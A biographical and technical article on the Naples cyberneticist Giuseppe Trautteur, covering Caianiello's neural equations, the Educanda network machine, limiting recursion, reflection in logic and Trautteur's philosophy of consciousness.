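# Giuseppe Trautteur (1936–2025): from Naples cybernetics to the philosophy of mind

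## Physics and the Naples cybernetics group, to 1968

Giuseppe Trautteur (1936–2025) was an Italian physicist and cyberneticist who worked in Naples from the early 1960s. He first built electronic models of nerve networks, then taught the theory of computation, and later wrote about consciousness and free will. In *Giuseppe Trautteur (1936-2025)*, the death notice of the Italian Association of Cognitive Sciences, Cevolani (2025) credits him with a crucial role in theoretical and philosophical thinking about cybernetics, minds and machines. In *Morte di un cibernetico napoletano*, Lieto (2025) calls him the last great cyberneticist of the school that the physicist Eduardo Caianiello founded in Naples.

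Little is on record about his training. The University of Naples Federico II's staff page, *Trautteur, Giuseppe*, lists him in the Department of Physical Sciences. Tamburrini, in *Dal Gruppo di Cibernetica dell’Istituto di Fisica Teorica al Corso di Laurea*, the fullest history of the Naples group, counts him among the young researchers who took part in its early work. Neither Tamburrini, who drew on conversations with Trautteur, nor Cevolani gives the year of his degree, his thesis title or his supervisor. The earliest firm record of him is in a volume that Italy's National Research Council (CNR) published in 1964, covering the group's research in the academic year 1961–62. Trautteur, then in his mid-twenties, was one of its nine editors and co-wrote one of its reports.

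### Cybernetics in a physics institute

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in a 1948 book. One of its main ideas is feedback, in which a system registers the effect of its last action and adjusts the next one, as a thermostat does with a heater. Termini (2023), in *All’ombra di nuove scienze in fiore*, describes the core of the program as an attempt at a single theory of information, feedback and complexity for both animals and artifacts. Caianiello's definition was similarly broad, covering any complex dynamic system whose parts work by exchanging information. His examples were brains, social organisms and logical networks.

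Cybernetics grew up among theoretical physicists in Naples partly because of Caianiello's own history. He took his physics degree in Naples in 1944 and a doctorate at the University of Rochester in 1950, according to *Prof. Eduardo R. Caianiello*, a biography from IIASS, the research institute he later founded near Salerno. In 1954 Enrico Fermi promoted seminars on computing and cybernetics at the University of Rome. Caianiello heard Wiener speak there and met Valentino Braitenberg, a psychiatrist and neuroanatomist who was then a volunteer assistant at the university's clinic for nervous and mental diseases. The following year Caianiello won the chair of theoretical physics in Naples. Gianoli (2023) recounts in *L'avventura napoletana della cibernetica* that his new Institute of Theoretical Physics got under way once he had secured a whole pavilion in the city's trade-fair district. Werner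 Heisenberg attended the inauguration in January 1958.

Italian physicists of the 1950s pushed hard for computers to serve national research, and Tamburrini points out that computing and cybernetics were not yet clearly distinguished. When a 1961 reform allowed physics degrees to offer separate tracks, Caianiello used it to open a cybernetics option within the applied track.

The Naples group formally began in 1958. That July Braitenberg and two colleagues, Francesco Lauria and Nello Onesto, attended a summer school on information theory that Caianiello directed at Varenna, on Lake Como. Wiener came to Naples that autumn as visiting professor for a term and returned to lecture in 1960 and 1962. By the time of the 1964 volume the group had three departments: one for theory, one for neuroanatomy and physiology, and one for electronics. The theorists used some of the anatomists' data on real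 neurons to check and refine their models. Braitenberg studied the part of the frog's brain that handles vision, and worked with Cloe Taddei on how a fly's eyes trigger its landing reaction.

Most Wednesdays the researchers met at a villa in Cuma, near the cave of the Sibyl. Aldo de Luca, one of the younger members, remembered a blackboard, a stove for the winter, and a gong at about five o'clock, followed by tea. Their discussions ranged from models of the nervous system to fine points of mathematics.

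### Caianiello's equations

The theory that unified all this appeared in Caianiello's *Outline of a Theory of Thought-Processes and Thinking Machines* (1961). It built on the work of the neuroscientist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts. In 1943 they had combined propositional logic with Alan Turing's notion of computation to produce a calculus of neural behavior, as *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains. Caianiello treated their logical networks as special cases of his own. He did not consider his equations strikingly new, and thought any neurophysiologist who wanted to put the matter into arithmetic would write much the same ones. He valued the equations because they made it possible to pose exact problems about their solutions.

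His "neuronic" equation governs fast changes, the firing of neurons from one moment to the next:

$$u_h(t+\tau) = \mathbf{1}\left[\sum_k \sum_r a_{hk}^{(r)}\, u_k(t - r\tau) - s_h\right]$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $u_h(t)$ is the state of neuron $h$ at time $t$: 1 if it is firing and 0 if it is not.
- $\tau$ is the fixed time step, which stands for the delay between receiving pulses and firing.
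- $k$ runs over all the neurons in the network, and $r$ (0, 1, 2 and so on) counts how many steps before $t$ a pulse left neuron $k$.
- $a_{hk}^{(r)}$ is the coupling coefficient, the strength with which that pulse acts on $h$. A positive value excites $h$, a negative value inhibits it, and zero means no connection.
- $s_h$ is the threshold of neuron $h$.
- $\mathbf{1}[x]$ is the step function, equal to 1 if $x$ is greater than 0 and to 0 otherwise.

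In the formula, a neuron adds up the weighted pulses reaching it and fires one step later if the total exceeds its threshold. (Later papers, such as *Study of all the periods of a Neuronal Recurrence Equation* (Ebélé and Ndoundam, 2015), also let it fire when the total equals the threshold.) A neuron can also act on itself. Caianiello made these self-couplings strongly negative for a while after each firing, which reproduces the refractory period, the short time in which a real neuron cannot fire again.

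The "mnemonic" equation governs slow changes, those in the couplings themselves. If we keep only the couplings with $r = 0$ and drop that index, the version he proposed for excitatory connections is:

$$\frac{da_{hk}}{dt} = \Big(\alpha\, u_k(t-\tau)\, u_h(t) - \beta\, \mathbf{1}\big[a_{hk}(t) - a_{hk}(0)\big]\Big)\, a_{hk}(t)\, \mathbf{1}\big[A - a_{hk}(t)\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning, $\beta$ the slower speed of forgetting, and $A$ the maximum coupling. The product $u_k(t-\tau)\,u_h(t)$ equals 1 only when $k$ fired and $h$ fired one step later, so the coupling grows only then. Otherwise it falls back toward its starting value. If it reaches $A$, it stays there permanently, which is how Caianiello represented permanent memory. A coupling that starts at zero stays at zero, so learning never creates a connection that the inherited wiring lacks.

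This kind of growth is close to a rule the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949, which later writers shortened to "neurons that fire together wire together."

Caianiello separated the two equations by assuming that couplings change much more slowly than firing, so that one can treat them as fixed when calculating the activity. He called this the adiabatic learning hypothesis and compared it to a standard approximation in molecular physics, in which one first computes the motion of the light, fast electrons as if the heavy nuclei stood still. He argued from biology that electroshock or concussion erases what a person learned in the preceding minutes but leaves older memories intact. He inferred that the brain needs about that long to turn passing activity into lasting change.

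With the couplings frozen, a network can reverberate, meaning that it keeps repeating a cycle of activity after its input has stopped. Caianiello placed reverberation at the center of his theory. Suppose a network has just three neurons, where neuron 1 excites neuron 2, neuron 2 excites neuron 3, and neuron 3 excites neuron 1. These three couplings are 1, all other couplings are 0, every threshold is ½, and $\tau$ is one unit of time. Each neuron then fires exactly one step after the neuron that excites it. If an outside pulse sets off neuron 1 at time 0, the network runs as follows.

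| Time | Neurons firing (1, 2, 3) | Totals reaching neurons 1, 2, 3 | Fires next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | Neuron 2 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | Neuron 3 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Neuron 1 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | Neuron 2 |

At time 3 the network returns to its initial state, so it has a reverberation of period three. In an ideal machine the pulse would circle forever.

If all three neurons in the same ring fire together, each re-excites the next and all of them stay on. Caianiello called this total excitation "epilepsy" and expected it to be the first thing a large machine would do. In this small ring, refractoriness stops it. If each neuron has a coupling of −1 to itself, the total input to every neuron when all are on is 1 − 1 = 0, which is below threshold, so the activity dies at the next step. The single circling pulse survives because it never reaches a neuron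 that has just fired.

If the couplings in the original ring can change, learning strengthens the connection from neuron 1 to neuron 2 during one of the three steps in each lap. Once the connection is above its starting value, forgetting weakens it during all three. Its logarithm then changes by $(\alpha - 3\beta)\tau$ per lap, so the path grows stronger if $\alpha > 3\beta$. A loop of $n$ neurons grows stronger if $\alpha > n\beta$, which is easier to satisfy for short loops. This fits Caianiello's claim that a machine repeatedly shown the same figure comes to favor the quickest reverberations, which involve the fewest neurons.

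Caianiello defined a thought operationally as a solution of the neuronic equations, and each reverberation as a pattern the machine knew. Recognizing a triangle meant settling into the reverberations that triangles evoke. These definitions do not establish that people think this way. His best physiological evidence came from Alfred Fessard, who had recorded reverberations lasting minutes among only four neurons. Caianiello regarded this as a "crucial, if only partial, confirmation".

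### Educanda and the silver synapses

A network of three neurons is easy to follow on paper, but a network of a hundred on-off neurons is not, because it has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. Ebélé and Ndoundam note that any finite network of this type must eventually fall into a cycle. To find out which cycles a particular network had and how long they lasted, one way was to build the network and watch it.

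Educanda was the project for doing so, and Trautteur wrote the report on it with Caianiello and Giuseppe Gambardella in the 1964 volume. Mario Saffiotti and Antonino Pirri gave technical support. The machine had about 100 artificial neurons made of vacuum tubes and electromechanical relays. Potentiometers (adjustable resistors) linked the neurons and fixed the network's architecture. The researchers set the resistances, applied various external inputs, and studied the cycles that followed. They also needed a digital computer, but the university had no adequate one, so they bought time on IBM machines at the Italsider steelworks in Bagnoli.

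Gambardella and Trautteur published the main experimental findings in *Experimental observations on a small active network* (*Kybernetik*, 1966), with partial funding from the US Air Force. Tamburrini cites the paper together with the Educanda report. The two men tried many patterns of connection in a random network of threshold switching elements. The probabilistic approach, which predicts the overall level of activity from statistics about the network, worked within its limits of validity, confirming earlier results by other researchers. Gambardella and Trautteur found no general relationship between the network's structure and its operation, except that the activity of the whole depended strongly on small variations in the single elements and in the pattern of connections. A small amount of random refractoriness, however, had a strong stabilizing effect.

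The stabilizing effect agrees with the 1961 theory, at least in spirit, since Caianiello had argued that no real machine of this kind would work properly without some form of control. His preferred method was to adjust the thresholds. The sensitivity is harder to reconcile with the theory, because Caianiello had counted it as a point in favor of his model that "suitably small" changes in couplings and thresholds leave the solutions exactly as they were. The three-neuron ring shows how both can be true. Its pulse keeps circling at any threshold from 0 to just under 1, but dies immediately at 1. In a large network some neurons are likely to be close to such a boundary at any given moment, and valves and relays are never perfectly uniform, so Caianiello's guarantee, though mathematically correct, was probably of little help to anyone building such a network.

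Educanda's potentiometers represented fixed couplings, so the machine implemented the neuronic half of the theory. For the mnemonic half, the group needed connections that changed with use. In 1965 Gambardella and Trautteur, with V. A. Rapisarda of the University of Catania and engineering help from Saffiotti, described electrochemical variable resistors based on silver. Such resistors usually work by using a current to deposit metal on an electrode or strip it away, so their resistance depends on the current that has already passed. The Naples researchers used their silver "synapses" to imitate learning by Hebb's rule. The connections themselves held the memory, without a separate store of numbers or a program to update them.

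In the study of brains, hardware like this could show that a mechanism was sufficient. If valves and relays that obey a simple threshold rule sustain cycles of activity, such cycles require nothing unique to living tissue. Experimenters could also measure every element of a machine, which no physiologist could do with a brain. Caianiello reckoned that detecting a long reverberation in the cortex under ordinary conditions would take innumerable microelectrodes, each in a different neuron.

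This work could not show that brains work this way. Caianiello was explicit that one unit of his machine need not match one neuron, and that he was modeling the nervous system's function, not its anatomy. He also acknowledged that almost nothing about learning was certain, so he had to rely on "plausible" hypotheses. A silver resistor that follows Hebb's rule shows that an engineer can build the rule, but physiologists would have to determine whether synapses follow it. In the 1966 paper, two researchers who could inspect every connection in a small network found no general way to derive its behavior from its structure, so a wiring diagram of the cortex was unlikely to explain much by itself.

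In these years Trautteur and others in the group also worked on natural language processing with Nullo Minissi, a professor at the Istituto Universitario Orientale in Naples who directed a linguistics laboratory there. Tamburrini mentions the collaboration as an example of the group's ties to the humanities, but describes no program or result from it.

The group lasted in its original form until 1968, when the CNR laboratory became autonomous and moved to Arco Felice, a few kilometers away, and Braitenberg left for Tübingen to co-direct a Max Planck institute. Explanations differ for why cybernetics itself then lost ground. Tamburrini reports the view that its goals were too ambitious for the tools available and that it never had a theory of information suited to living systems. Termini stresses that older disciplines could claim each of its successes as their own. His example is a theorem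 by the logician Stephen Kleene, who had set out to characterize what neural networks can do. Mathematicians now remember it as a result about formal languages, or even as algebra. Trautteur stayed at the university when the laboratory moved, and his own work soon shifted from networks toward logic and computation.

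## University posts, logic and computing, from 1968 to retirement

The split of 1968 left Naples with two centers of cybernetics. One was Caianiello's CNR laboratory at Arco Felice, later named the Istituto di Cibernetica, and the other was a cybernetics section that remained in the university's Institute of Theoretical Physics. In 1972 Caianiello moved to the University of Salerno. According to Tamburrini, Trautteur and Francesco Lauria were the early members who continued in the university section. Five younger researchers joined them: Ezio Catanzariti, Sergio Cavaliere, Giovanni Criscuolo, Salvatore Guccione and Eliana Minicozzi.

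Work on neural hardware continued at Arco Felice, where Ernesto Burattini and Francesco Marciano built Diana in 1969–70. This part-digital, part-analog machine used Educanda's design with transistors in place of valves. Antonino Pirri, who had worked on Educanda, helped them. Losing the workshop probably encouraged the university section to take up subjects that needed little equipment.

Trautteur seems never to have held a post at the CNR's Istituto di Cibernetica. He did work in a "Laboratory of Cybernetics", but before it separated from the university. The CNR's 1964 volume already used that name for the group inside the physics institute, four years before the name became official, so the group is easy to confuse with the Istituto. *Limiting recursion and the arithmetic hierarchy* (1975), by Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur, gives their address as the Institute of Theoretical Physics.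 Tamburrini names the CNR institute's researchers who helped to teach computer science at the university in the late 1990s, and lists Trautteur among the university's own staff.

### Courses and titles

Trautteur first taught in the cybernetics option of the physics degree. He took over Giacomo della Riccia's course on information theory, the mathematics of measuring and transmitting messages, though Tamburrini does not say in what year. When the section reorganized its teaching around the early 1980s, Lauria taught information theory together with neural networks, and Trautteur taught computability theory and functional programming languages.

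In functional programming, a program is a set of functions, and running it means working out their values. The idea comes from the lambda calculus, a notation that the logician Alonzo Church devised in the 1930s to define what it means to compute something. The Naples group had already met the idea in 1964, when Corrado Böhm and Wolf Gross presented a functional language named CUCH, after Haskell Curry and Church, at a school on automata that Caianiello directed at Ravello.

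In the 1998–99 academic year the Faculty of Sciences opened a five-year degree and a three-year diploma in computer science, built around the computing courses of the old cybernetics option. Trautteur and Lauria joined the teaching staff from cybernetics, which was still a separate subject in the official Italian classification, while four of their colleagues from the section were already classed as computer scientists. Teaching loads were heavy, and in later years up to 600 new students enrolled each year.

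His department, Physical Sciences, was active from 1988 to 2012, according to the University of Naples Federico II. Cevolani gives his final title as emeritus professor of computer science. Italian universities reserve that title for retired full professors, so he must have been one, but there is no firm date for his promotion to that rank or his retirement.

### What a machine can compute

As the section's courses changed, its members began research on computability, non-classical logics and automatic theorem proving. Artificial intelligence gradually replaced cybernetics as their general framework. AI shared the aims of cybernetics but emphasized algorithms and symbol manipulation more.

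Computability theory starts from a machine that Alan Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine moves along an endless tape of squares, reading and writing one symbol at a time. A finite table of rules determines its next action from its internal state and the symbol it is reading. According to Church's thesis, such a machine can compute anything a person could calculate by following definite rules.

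Because its tape is endless, a Turing machine can run forever without repeating itself, whereas a finite network such as Educanda must eventually fall into a cycle. This makes the Turing machine's future behavior much harder to predict.

Turing's work led to a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever halt. Suppose an algorithm $H$ could do so. We could then write a program $D$ that takes the text of any program and uses $H$ to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. $D$ then runs forever if the answer is yes and halts if it is no. Given its own text, $D$ would halt if and only if it did not halt. This is a contradiction, so $H$ cannot exist.

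### Answers in the limit

In *Limiting recursion* (1965), the mathematician E. Mark Gold studied algorithms that produce an endless series of guesses instead of a final answer. Such an algorithm solves a problem in the limit if, after some finite point, all its guesses are correct and the same.

The halting problem has an easy solution of this kind. Guess "this program never halts", run the program, and change the guess once if it does halt. In symbols, let $g(x,n)$ be 1 if program $x$ has halted within $n$ steps and 0 if it has not. The answer is

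$$f(x) = \lim_{n} g(x,n)$$

where the limit is the value at which the guesses settle. If the program halts at step 1,000, every guess before that step is wrong and every guess from then on is right. If it never halts, the first guess was right all along. In the second case, though, nobody watching the run can be sure of it.

Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur asked what happens if one takes limits of limits. They measured the result against the arithmetic hierarchy, Stephen Kleene's ranking of problems by their logical form. Each level builds on a relation $R$ that a machine can check:

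- A set is $\Sigma_1$ if $x$ belongs to it exactly when there is a $y$ for which $R(x,y)$ holds. The programs that halt form such a set, with $y$ as the step at which they stop.
- A set is $\Sigma_2$ if $x$ belongs to it exactly when there is a $y$ such that $R(x,y,z)$ holds for all $z$. Higher levels keep alternating "there is" and "for all".
- A set is $\Pi_k$ if its complement is $\Sigma_k$, and $\Delta_k$ if it is both $\Sigma_k$ and $\Pi_k$.

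Gold and the philosopher Hilary Putnam had each shown that a single limit decides exactly the $\Delta_2$ sets. The Naples paper generalized this result to $k$ limits, which decide exactly the $\Delta_{k+1}$ sets. Under the weaker requirement that the guesses settle when an input belongs to the set and not otherwise, $k$ limits capture exactly the $\Sigma_{k+1}$ sets.

Consider the question of whether a program halts on only finitely many inputs (numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on). This is a $\Sigma_2$ problem that one limit cannot decide, but two can. Define $h(x,n,m)$ as 0 if program $x$ halts within $m$ steps on some input larger than $n$ and no larger than $m$, and as 1 otherwise. Then

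$$\lim_{n}\,\lim_{m}\,h(x,n,m)$$

is 1 if the program halts on finitely many inputs and 0 if it halts on infinitely many. For a fixed $n$, the inner limit settles whether the program halts on any input above $n$. The outer limit then raises $n$. If there is a last input on which the program halts, $n$ eventually passes it and the value stays at 1. If there is none, the value is always 0.

The theorem answered an open question of Lenhart Schubert, who had studied repeated limits a year earlier and conjectured that $k$ limits are not enough to capture every $\Sigma_{2k}$ set when $k$ is greater than 1. Criscuolo and colleagues confirmed this and showed that $2k-1$ limits are enough, so a $\Sigma_4$ set may need three limits but never more. They also proved that a finite number of limits, applied to very simple functions, yields every function in the hierarchy.

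They also found a counterpart to the universal Turing machine, the single machine that can run any other machine's program. There is a fixed function $E$ such that every one-limit computation has the form $\lim_n E(i,x,n)$ for some number $i$, which serves as the program. To prove this, they designed a machine that stores its current guess on the tape as a row of 1s and does all its other work in a different symbol. The machine computes the next guess, compares it with the old one, rewrites the 1s only if the two differ, and starts again. Counting the 1s gives the current guess at any moment.

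### Processes and procedures

Criscuolo and colleagues accepted that the limit operation goes beyond Church's thesis. Unlike an ordinary computation, which halts when it succeeds, a limit computation never indicates that it has reached its last guess. They still thought the results were "effective enough" to be of interest in the study of learning and approximation, where a learner can act on a belief before it is final.

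They based their argument for this on a difference between one limit and two. With one limit, anyone who has to act can use the latest guess and be "certain to be wrong only finitely many times". With two limits this fails. In the example above, each value of $n$ has its own series of guesses about whether the program halts on any input above $n$. Only finitely many of these series settle on the wrong answer to the original question, but no algorithm can combine them into one series that is sure to end up right. Schubert had proposed an "expanding community" of procedures as the natural extension of a single procedure. The Naples authors replied that such a community differs in principle from an individual machine, and suggested that the difference might help to define what an individual system is.

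They also distinguished a procedure from a process. A procedure is a means to a result, while a process "just happens, as physical processes do", even if someone can use it to compute. They came to feel that the number of steps is no longer a natural measure of complexity when a process never stops, and that the measure should be how intricate a path the process follows through its possible states. They did not define this idea formally. It is close to the older cybernetic work, since Trautteur and Gambardella had studied Educanda by watching what it did, with no final output.

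The paper's three authors credited their interest in the subject to conversations with Pantaleo Aloisio, who gave seminars on computability in Naples, and with the American computer scientists Manuel and Lenore Blum, who were visiting professors there in 1972. The paper also reflects the political climate in Naples, where students and junior staff had been campaigning to reform the university since 1965. The authors ended by wondering whether even strict ideas of mathematical proof depend on society, with "a more permissive society giving rise to more permissive standards of evidence".

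Trautteur wrote his other paper of 1975, *On Reversibility in Cellular Automata*, with Salvatore Di Gregorio. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at the same time, using the same rule based on each cell's own state and those of its neighbors. The automaton is reversible if every pattern of the whole grid has exactly one predecessor, so one can run it backward. Suppose each cell in an endless row holds 0 or 1. If every cell copies its left neighbor, the pattern shifts to the right and one can shift it back. If instead each cell becomes 0 when it matches its right neighbor and 1 when it does not, a row of all 0s and a row of all 1s both become all 0s, so one cannot tell which of them was the starting row. Durand-Lose (2000) explains in *Reversible space-time simulation of cellular automata* that reversible systems interest researchers because they preserve information and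 energy and allow unambiguous backtracking. The subject suited a physicist, since the basic laws of mechanics are also reversible.

### Logical reflection and the 1983 note

In 1980–81 Richard Weyhrauch came to Naples as a visiting professor. At Stanford he had developed FOL, a program for checking proofs in formal logic. He worked with Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur on proofs that use reflection principles and on families of interacting logical theories.

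A reflection principle connects what a formal system $S$ can prove with what is true. For any statement $\varphi$ it has the form

$$\mathrm{Prov}_S(\ulcorner \varphi \urcorner) \rightarrow \varphi$$

which reads "if $S$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$". Anyone who trusts $S$ should accept this, but by Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems a consistent system that includes arithmetic cannot prove every instance for itself. To see why, let $\varphi$ be the false statement $0=1$. The principle then amounts to the claim that $S$ is consistent, which is exactly what such a system cannot prove. Adding the principle therefore produces a stronger system, which has an unproved reflection principle of its own, and so on.

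Reflection can also save a reasoning program many steps. Suppose a program is given $A_1$ and a chain of 999 implications, from "$A_1$ implies $A_2$" up to "$A_{999}$ implies $A_{1000}$". Deriving $A_{1000}$ directly takes 999 steps. In a second theory, about proofs, the program can show once that the end of any such chain is provable, then use reflection to assert $A_{1000}$ in the first theory. A program with both theories can reason about its own reasoning. This capacity does not make the program aware of anything, but it became important to Trautteur when he turned to consciousness. Weyhrauch contributed to the volume from Trautteur's 1991 workshop in Venice.

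Trautteur addressed philosophy directly in *A novel interaction between AI and philosophy* (1983), a short note for the newsletter of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery. The note starts from the premise that most philosophical systems are supposedly true descriptions of reality or some part of it. AI researchers of the time were also writing descriptions, in logic, to give programs knowledge to reason with, so the comparison was natural. Tamburrini's history does not discuss the note, and it is uncertain what form of interaction Trautteur had in mind.

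### Later applied papers and doctoral students

From the late 1990s Trautteur also worked on a wide range of applied problems. *Giuseppe Trautteur*, an online bibliography of his computing papers, includes two on Kolmogorov complexity, from 1997 and 2000. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a million characters that repeat "01", but almost certainly not a million random ones. No algorithm can compute this length for every string, but an algorithm can approach it in the limit by keeping the shortest program found so far. Both papers used genetic programming, which creates new programs by varying and recombining the better ones. Such a search can miss the shortest program, so it gives an upper estimate of the complexity. The 2000 paper, with Ivanoe De Falco and three others, applied the method to compressing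 strings. Trautteur also studied how people control their balance when standing, with Fausto Passariello (2002 and 2003), and built an agent-based simulation of the Battle of Trafalgar with Raniero Virgilio (2003) to compare it with analytical methods. In an agent-based simulation, the course of the battle emerges from the actions of many separate agents, whereas an analytical model describes it with equations.

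His doctoral students did research closer to neuroscience. The university's catalogue lists two doctoral theses from 2007 under his name, presumably because he supervised them. One presents a robotic model for recognizing actions, and the other combines eye tracking with computer modeling to study how people draw. That same year, Massimiliano Sorrentino, a particle physics graduate, completed a physics doctorate under Trautteur on open problems in neuroscience. According to Essentia Foundation's *Massimiliano Sorrentino, PhD*, Trautteur introduced Sorrentino to the problem of how mind relates to matter.

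## Consciousness, virtual machines and reflexion, 1989 to 2017

The CNR ran a national robotics project from 1989 to 1993, and the university's cybernetics section contributed research on high-level control and on communication with robots. Trautteur used the project to ask whether automata could have introspection, reflection and other marks of human consciousness, a question engineers did not usually address. In June 1991 he organized a Workshop on Consciousness at the Cini Foundation in Venice, where computer scientists, roboticists, neurophysiologists and psychologists discussed the prospects for designing such automata.

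The resulting volume was Trautteur's *Consciousness* (1995). According to Tamburrini, its contributors included the AI researcher Luc Steels, the biologists George Reeke and Gerald Edelman, the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi and the neurophysiologists Lamberto Maffei and Lucia Galli-Resta.

Another contributor, the psychologist Julian Jaynes, rejected the whole aim. He was known for a 1976 book claiming that people became conscious only about three thousand years ago. In *The Diachronicity of Consciousness*, Jaynes (1995) held that nobody can understand consciousness apart from its history, and that a computer therefore cannot simulate it. If so, whether a computer could be conscious is moot. The inference from history to computers looks weak, though, because on Jaynes's own account each child acquires in a few years what a culture took far longer to develop, and it is not obvious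 why a program could not also start from what the culture has already developed.

### Loops

In October 1997, at a school on biocybernetics in Casamicciola, on the island of Ischia, Trautteur and his colleagues Cordeschi and Tamburrini looked for a feature shared by rival accounts of consciousness. They found that nearly all of them relied on loops, with the possible exception of theories based on quantum mechanics (*The notion of loop in the study of consciousness*, 1999).

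They sorted the loops into two classes. Loops of control are feedback between an organism and its environment. Loops of self-reference occur when a system represents or acts on itself, as a program does when it reads its own code.

The psychologist Jeffrey Gray had recently proposed that the contents of consciousness are the output of a comparator in the brain, which checks sensory input against the brain's predictions. In their main comparison, Cordeschi and colleagues set this model beside an early cybernetic model of a self-observing system by Donald MacKay, who had lectured on a course in Naples in 1962. They judged Gray's model practically indistinguishable from the cybernetic kind.

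They saw no conclusive evidence that consciousness needs loops, but they thought loops were as good a candidate as any for a list of its essential ingredients. Loops alone are certainly not enough, since a thermostat has one.

### "Some remarks about consciousness"

Five years later, Trautteur (2004) set out his own position in *Some remarks about consciousness*, in 23 numbered points with comments, some of them finished arguments and others little more than notes. He signed the paper as full professor of cybernetics, so he held that rank by then.

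He began by saying that there was no viable theory of consciousness. Distinguished authors had offered ideas about how consciousness works, but nobody had made clear what a theory of it should explain, or even what counts as a fact about it. Science works with what anyone can observe, but an experience is available only to the person who has it. Trautteur thought that studies with objective results, such as measured delays in perception or the effects of brain damage, might be the only legitimate studies of consciousness so far, and he admitted that his own text was not one of them.

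Trautteur then separated cognition from consciousness. By cognition he meant activities such as deduction, planning, playing games, memory and pattern recognition, and he held that none of them needs a subject, someone for whom the activity means something. His best example was logic. In 1930 Gödel proved the completeness theorem: whenever a conclusion follows from a set of premises in standard (first-order) logic, a finite formal proof of it exists. A machine that lists every possible proof will therefore eventually reach every correct conclusion without understanding any of them. Trautteur suggested that one could regard this theorem as the first great result of artificial intelligence, decades before the field had a name. But a good reasoner also judges which conclusions are worth having, and a list of all the valid ones doesn't show that.

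He took a similar view of information. Communication engineers, computer scientists and molecular biologists each use the word in a precise sense, and none of these senses includes the everyday idea that information means something to somebody. He argued that organisms and machines exchange signals, and that any further meaning is "in the eye of the beholder".

Trautteur placed common-sense reasoning, machine translation and speech recognition at the "watershed" between cognition and true understanding because the older AI had failed at all three. Machines now translate text and transcribe speech well enough for everyday professional use, and engineers can explain how without supposing that the machines feel anything. This supports his claim that cognition needs no subject, but it also puts both tasks on the cognition side of the watershed, so success at them is no longer a sign of understanding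 in his sense.

He then reviewed the proposed explanations of experience itself. Some writers appealed to quantum physics, particularly to coherent states, in which many particles behave as a single quantum system. Trautteur saw no sign of large-scale coherent states in the brain that anyone could definitely connect with consciousness. He also found this appeal ironic, because physicists were still trying to remove the conscious observer from their own theory of measurement.

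Trautteur was certain that a conscious system must be large and intricate, but he compared hoping that complexity alone would produce consciousness to shaking an alchemist's test tube and expecting a little man to appear. He also rejected intentionality, the "aboutness" of mental states that philosophers since Franz Brentano have emphasized, as an explanation. Intentionality already belongs to first-person experience, so using it to explain experience in natural terms begs the question.

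### Introspection and reflexion

Writers on consciousness commonly rank its forms from simple awareness, through felt experience, to a "higher-order" consciousness that includes reasoning about oneself. Trautteur thought this ranking obscured which form is hardest to explain. He called felt experience "plain" consciousness and identified it with what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the hard problem of why there is any experience at all. Explaining most of the supposedly higher abilities is among Chalmers's easy problems, which scientists can expect to solve by ordinary methods.

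Introspection, in which an agent examines its own states, is the clearest case. It becomes difficult when the agent tries to examine the parts that are doing the examining. Logicians had studied this difficulty since Gödel and Turing, and programmers had used the results in operating systems. An operating system can report how much memory each program is using, including the program that makes the report, but Trautteur saw no consciousness in this.

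He used this point against higher-order theories, on which a mental state is conscious when the person has a thought about it. If thoughts are just symbolic activity, machines already have thoughts about thoughts and should be conscious. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls tentatively accepted this, provided the machine's symbols have the right connection to the world. Antonio Damasio, another neuroscientist, rejected it because machines are not alive. A defender of these theories could also deny the premise and say that a thought is more than a symbol referring to another symbol, but would then have to explain what more it is.

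Trautteur thought that what introspection lacks is reflexion, which he described as the "total folding over ourselves" that people experience as their own identity. He tried to define it three times:

- the presence of the self to itself;
- the identity of the owner of an experience with what is owned;
- a process that experiences itself, and in doing so constitutes the subject.

He conceded that all three come close to breaking the principle of identity, because each treats one thing as if it were two. Damasio was the only author he could find who had really tackled the matter. In Damasio's account, the brain represents its own changing state while it is representing something else. Both Trautteur and Damasio considered this a metaphor.

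Reflexion seemed to Trautteur to be necessary for consciousness, but he did not claim that it was sufficient. He based this view on introspection. Even if engineers built reflexion into a machine, it would still be an open question why there are feelings and someone who has them.

Even so, he thought it entirely possible that artificial systems would become conscious, more likely by accident than by design, as a by-product of attempts to imitate human behavior. But if, as he held, there is no theory of consciousness and intelligent behavior does not require consciousness, engineers who produced a conscious machine by accident would have no reliable way to find out.

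### Virtual machines

Trautteur suspected that consciousness belongs to the fast, current behavior of a physical system, and that slower processes such as learning only supply its contents. He expected the system to be ordinary, large-scale and deterministic, with stable orbits, or persistent patterns of motion. Such an orbit is somewhat independent of the things that move in it and can serve as a building block for something else. For example, a pulse can keep circling a ring of three neurons although no neuron stays on. He called such systems "semi-adiabatic", a term that recalls Caianiello's separation of fast and slow changes. But his main model of a process that can count as a thing was the virtual machine.

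An interpreter is a program that runs other programs. Valitutti and Trautteur (2017), in *Providing Self-Aware Systems with Reflexivity*, used one of the shortest, an interpreter for the programming language Lisp that is itself written in Lisp. Its central function is called `eval`. Suppose we give it the expression `(car '(a b))`, in which `car` means "take the first item" and the quotation mark means "treat what follows as data". It proceeds as follows:

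1. `eval` looks at the first symbol, finds `car`, and selects the rule for that symbol.
2. The rule requires the value of the rest, so `eval` calls itself on `'(a b)`.
3. Because of the quotation mark, this second call returns the list `(a b)` unchanged.
4. The first call takes the first item of that list and returns `a`.

No one has built a physical machine that runs this inner Lisp. A processor runs a Lisp system, which runs `eval`, which runs the expression. Yet the inner machine is effective, and its answer really is `a`. Trautteur made a similar point about universal Turing machines. He was interested less in the fact that one machine can imitate all others than in the fact that codes exist at all, pieces of material text that make one physical machine behave as another. Since the second machine can also be universal, the levels can be stacked. He considered this a legitimate use of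 the word "level", which he elsewhere called a useful but dangerous metaphor.

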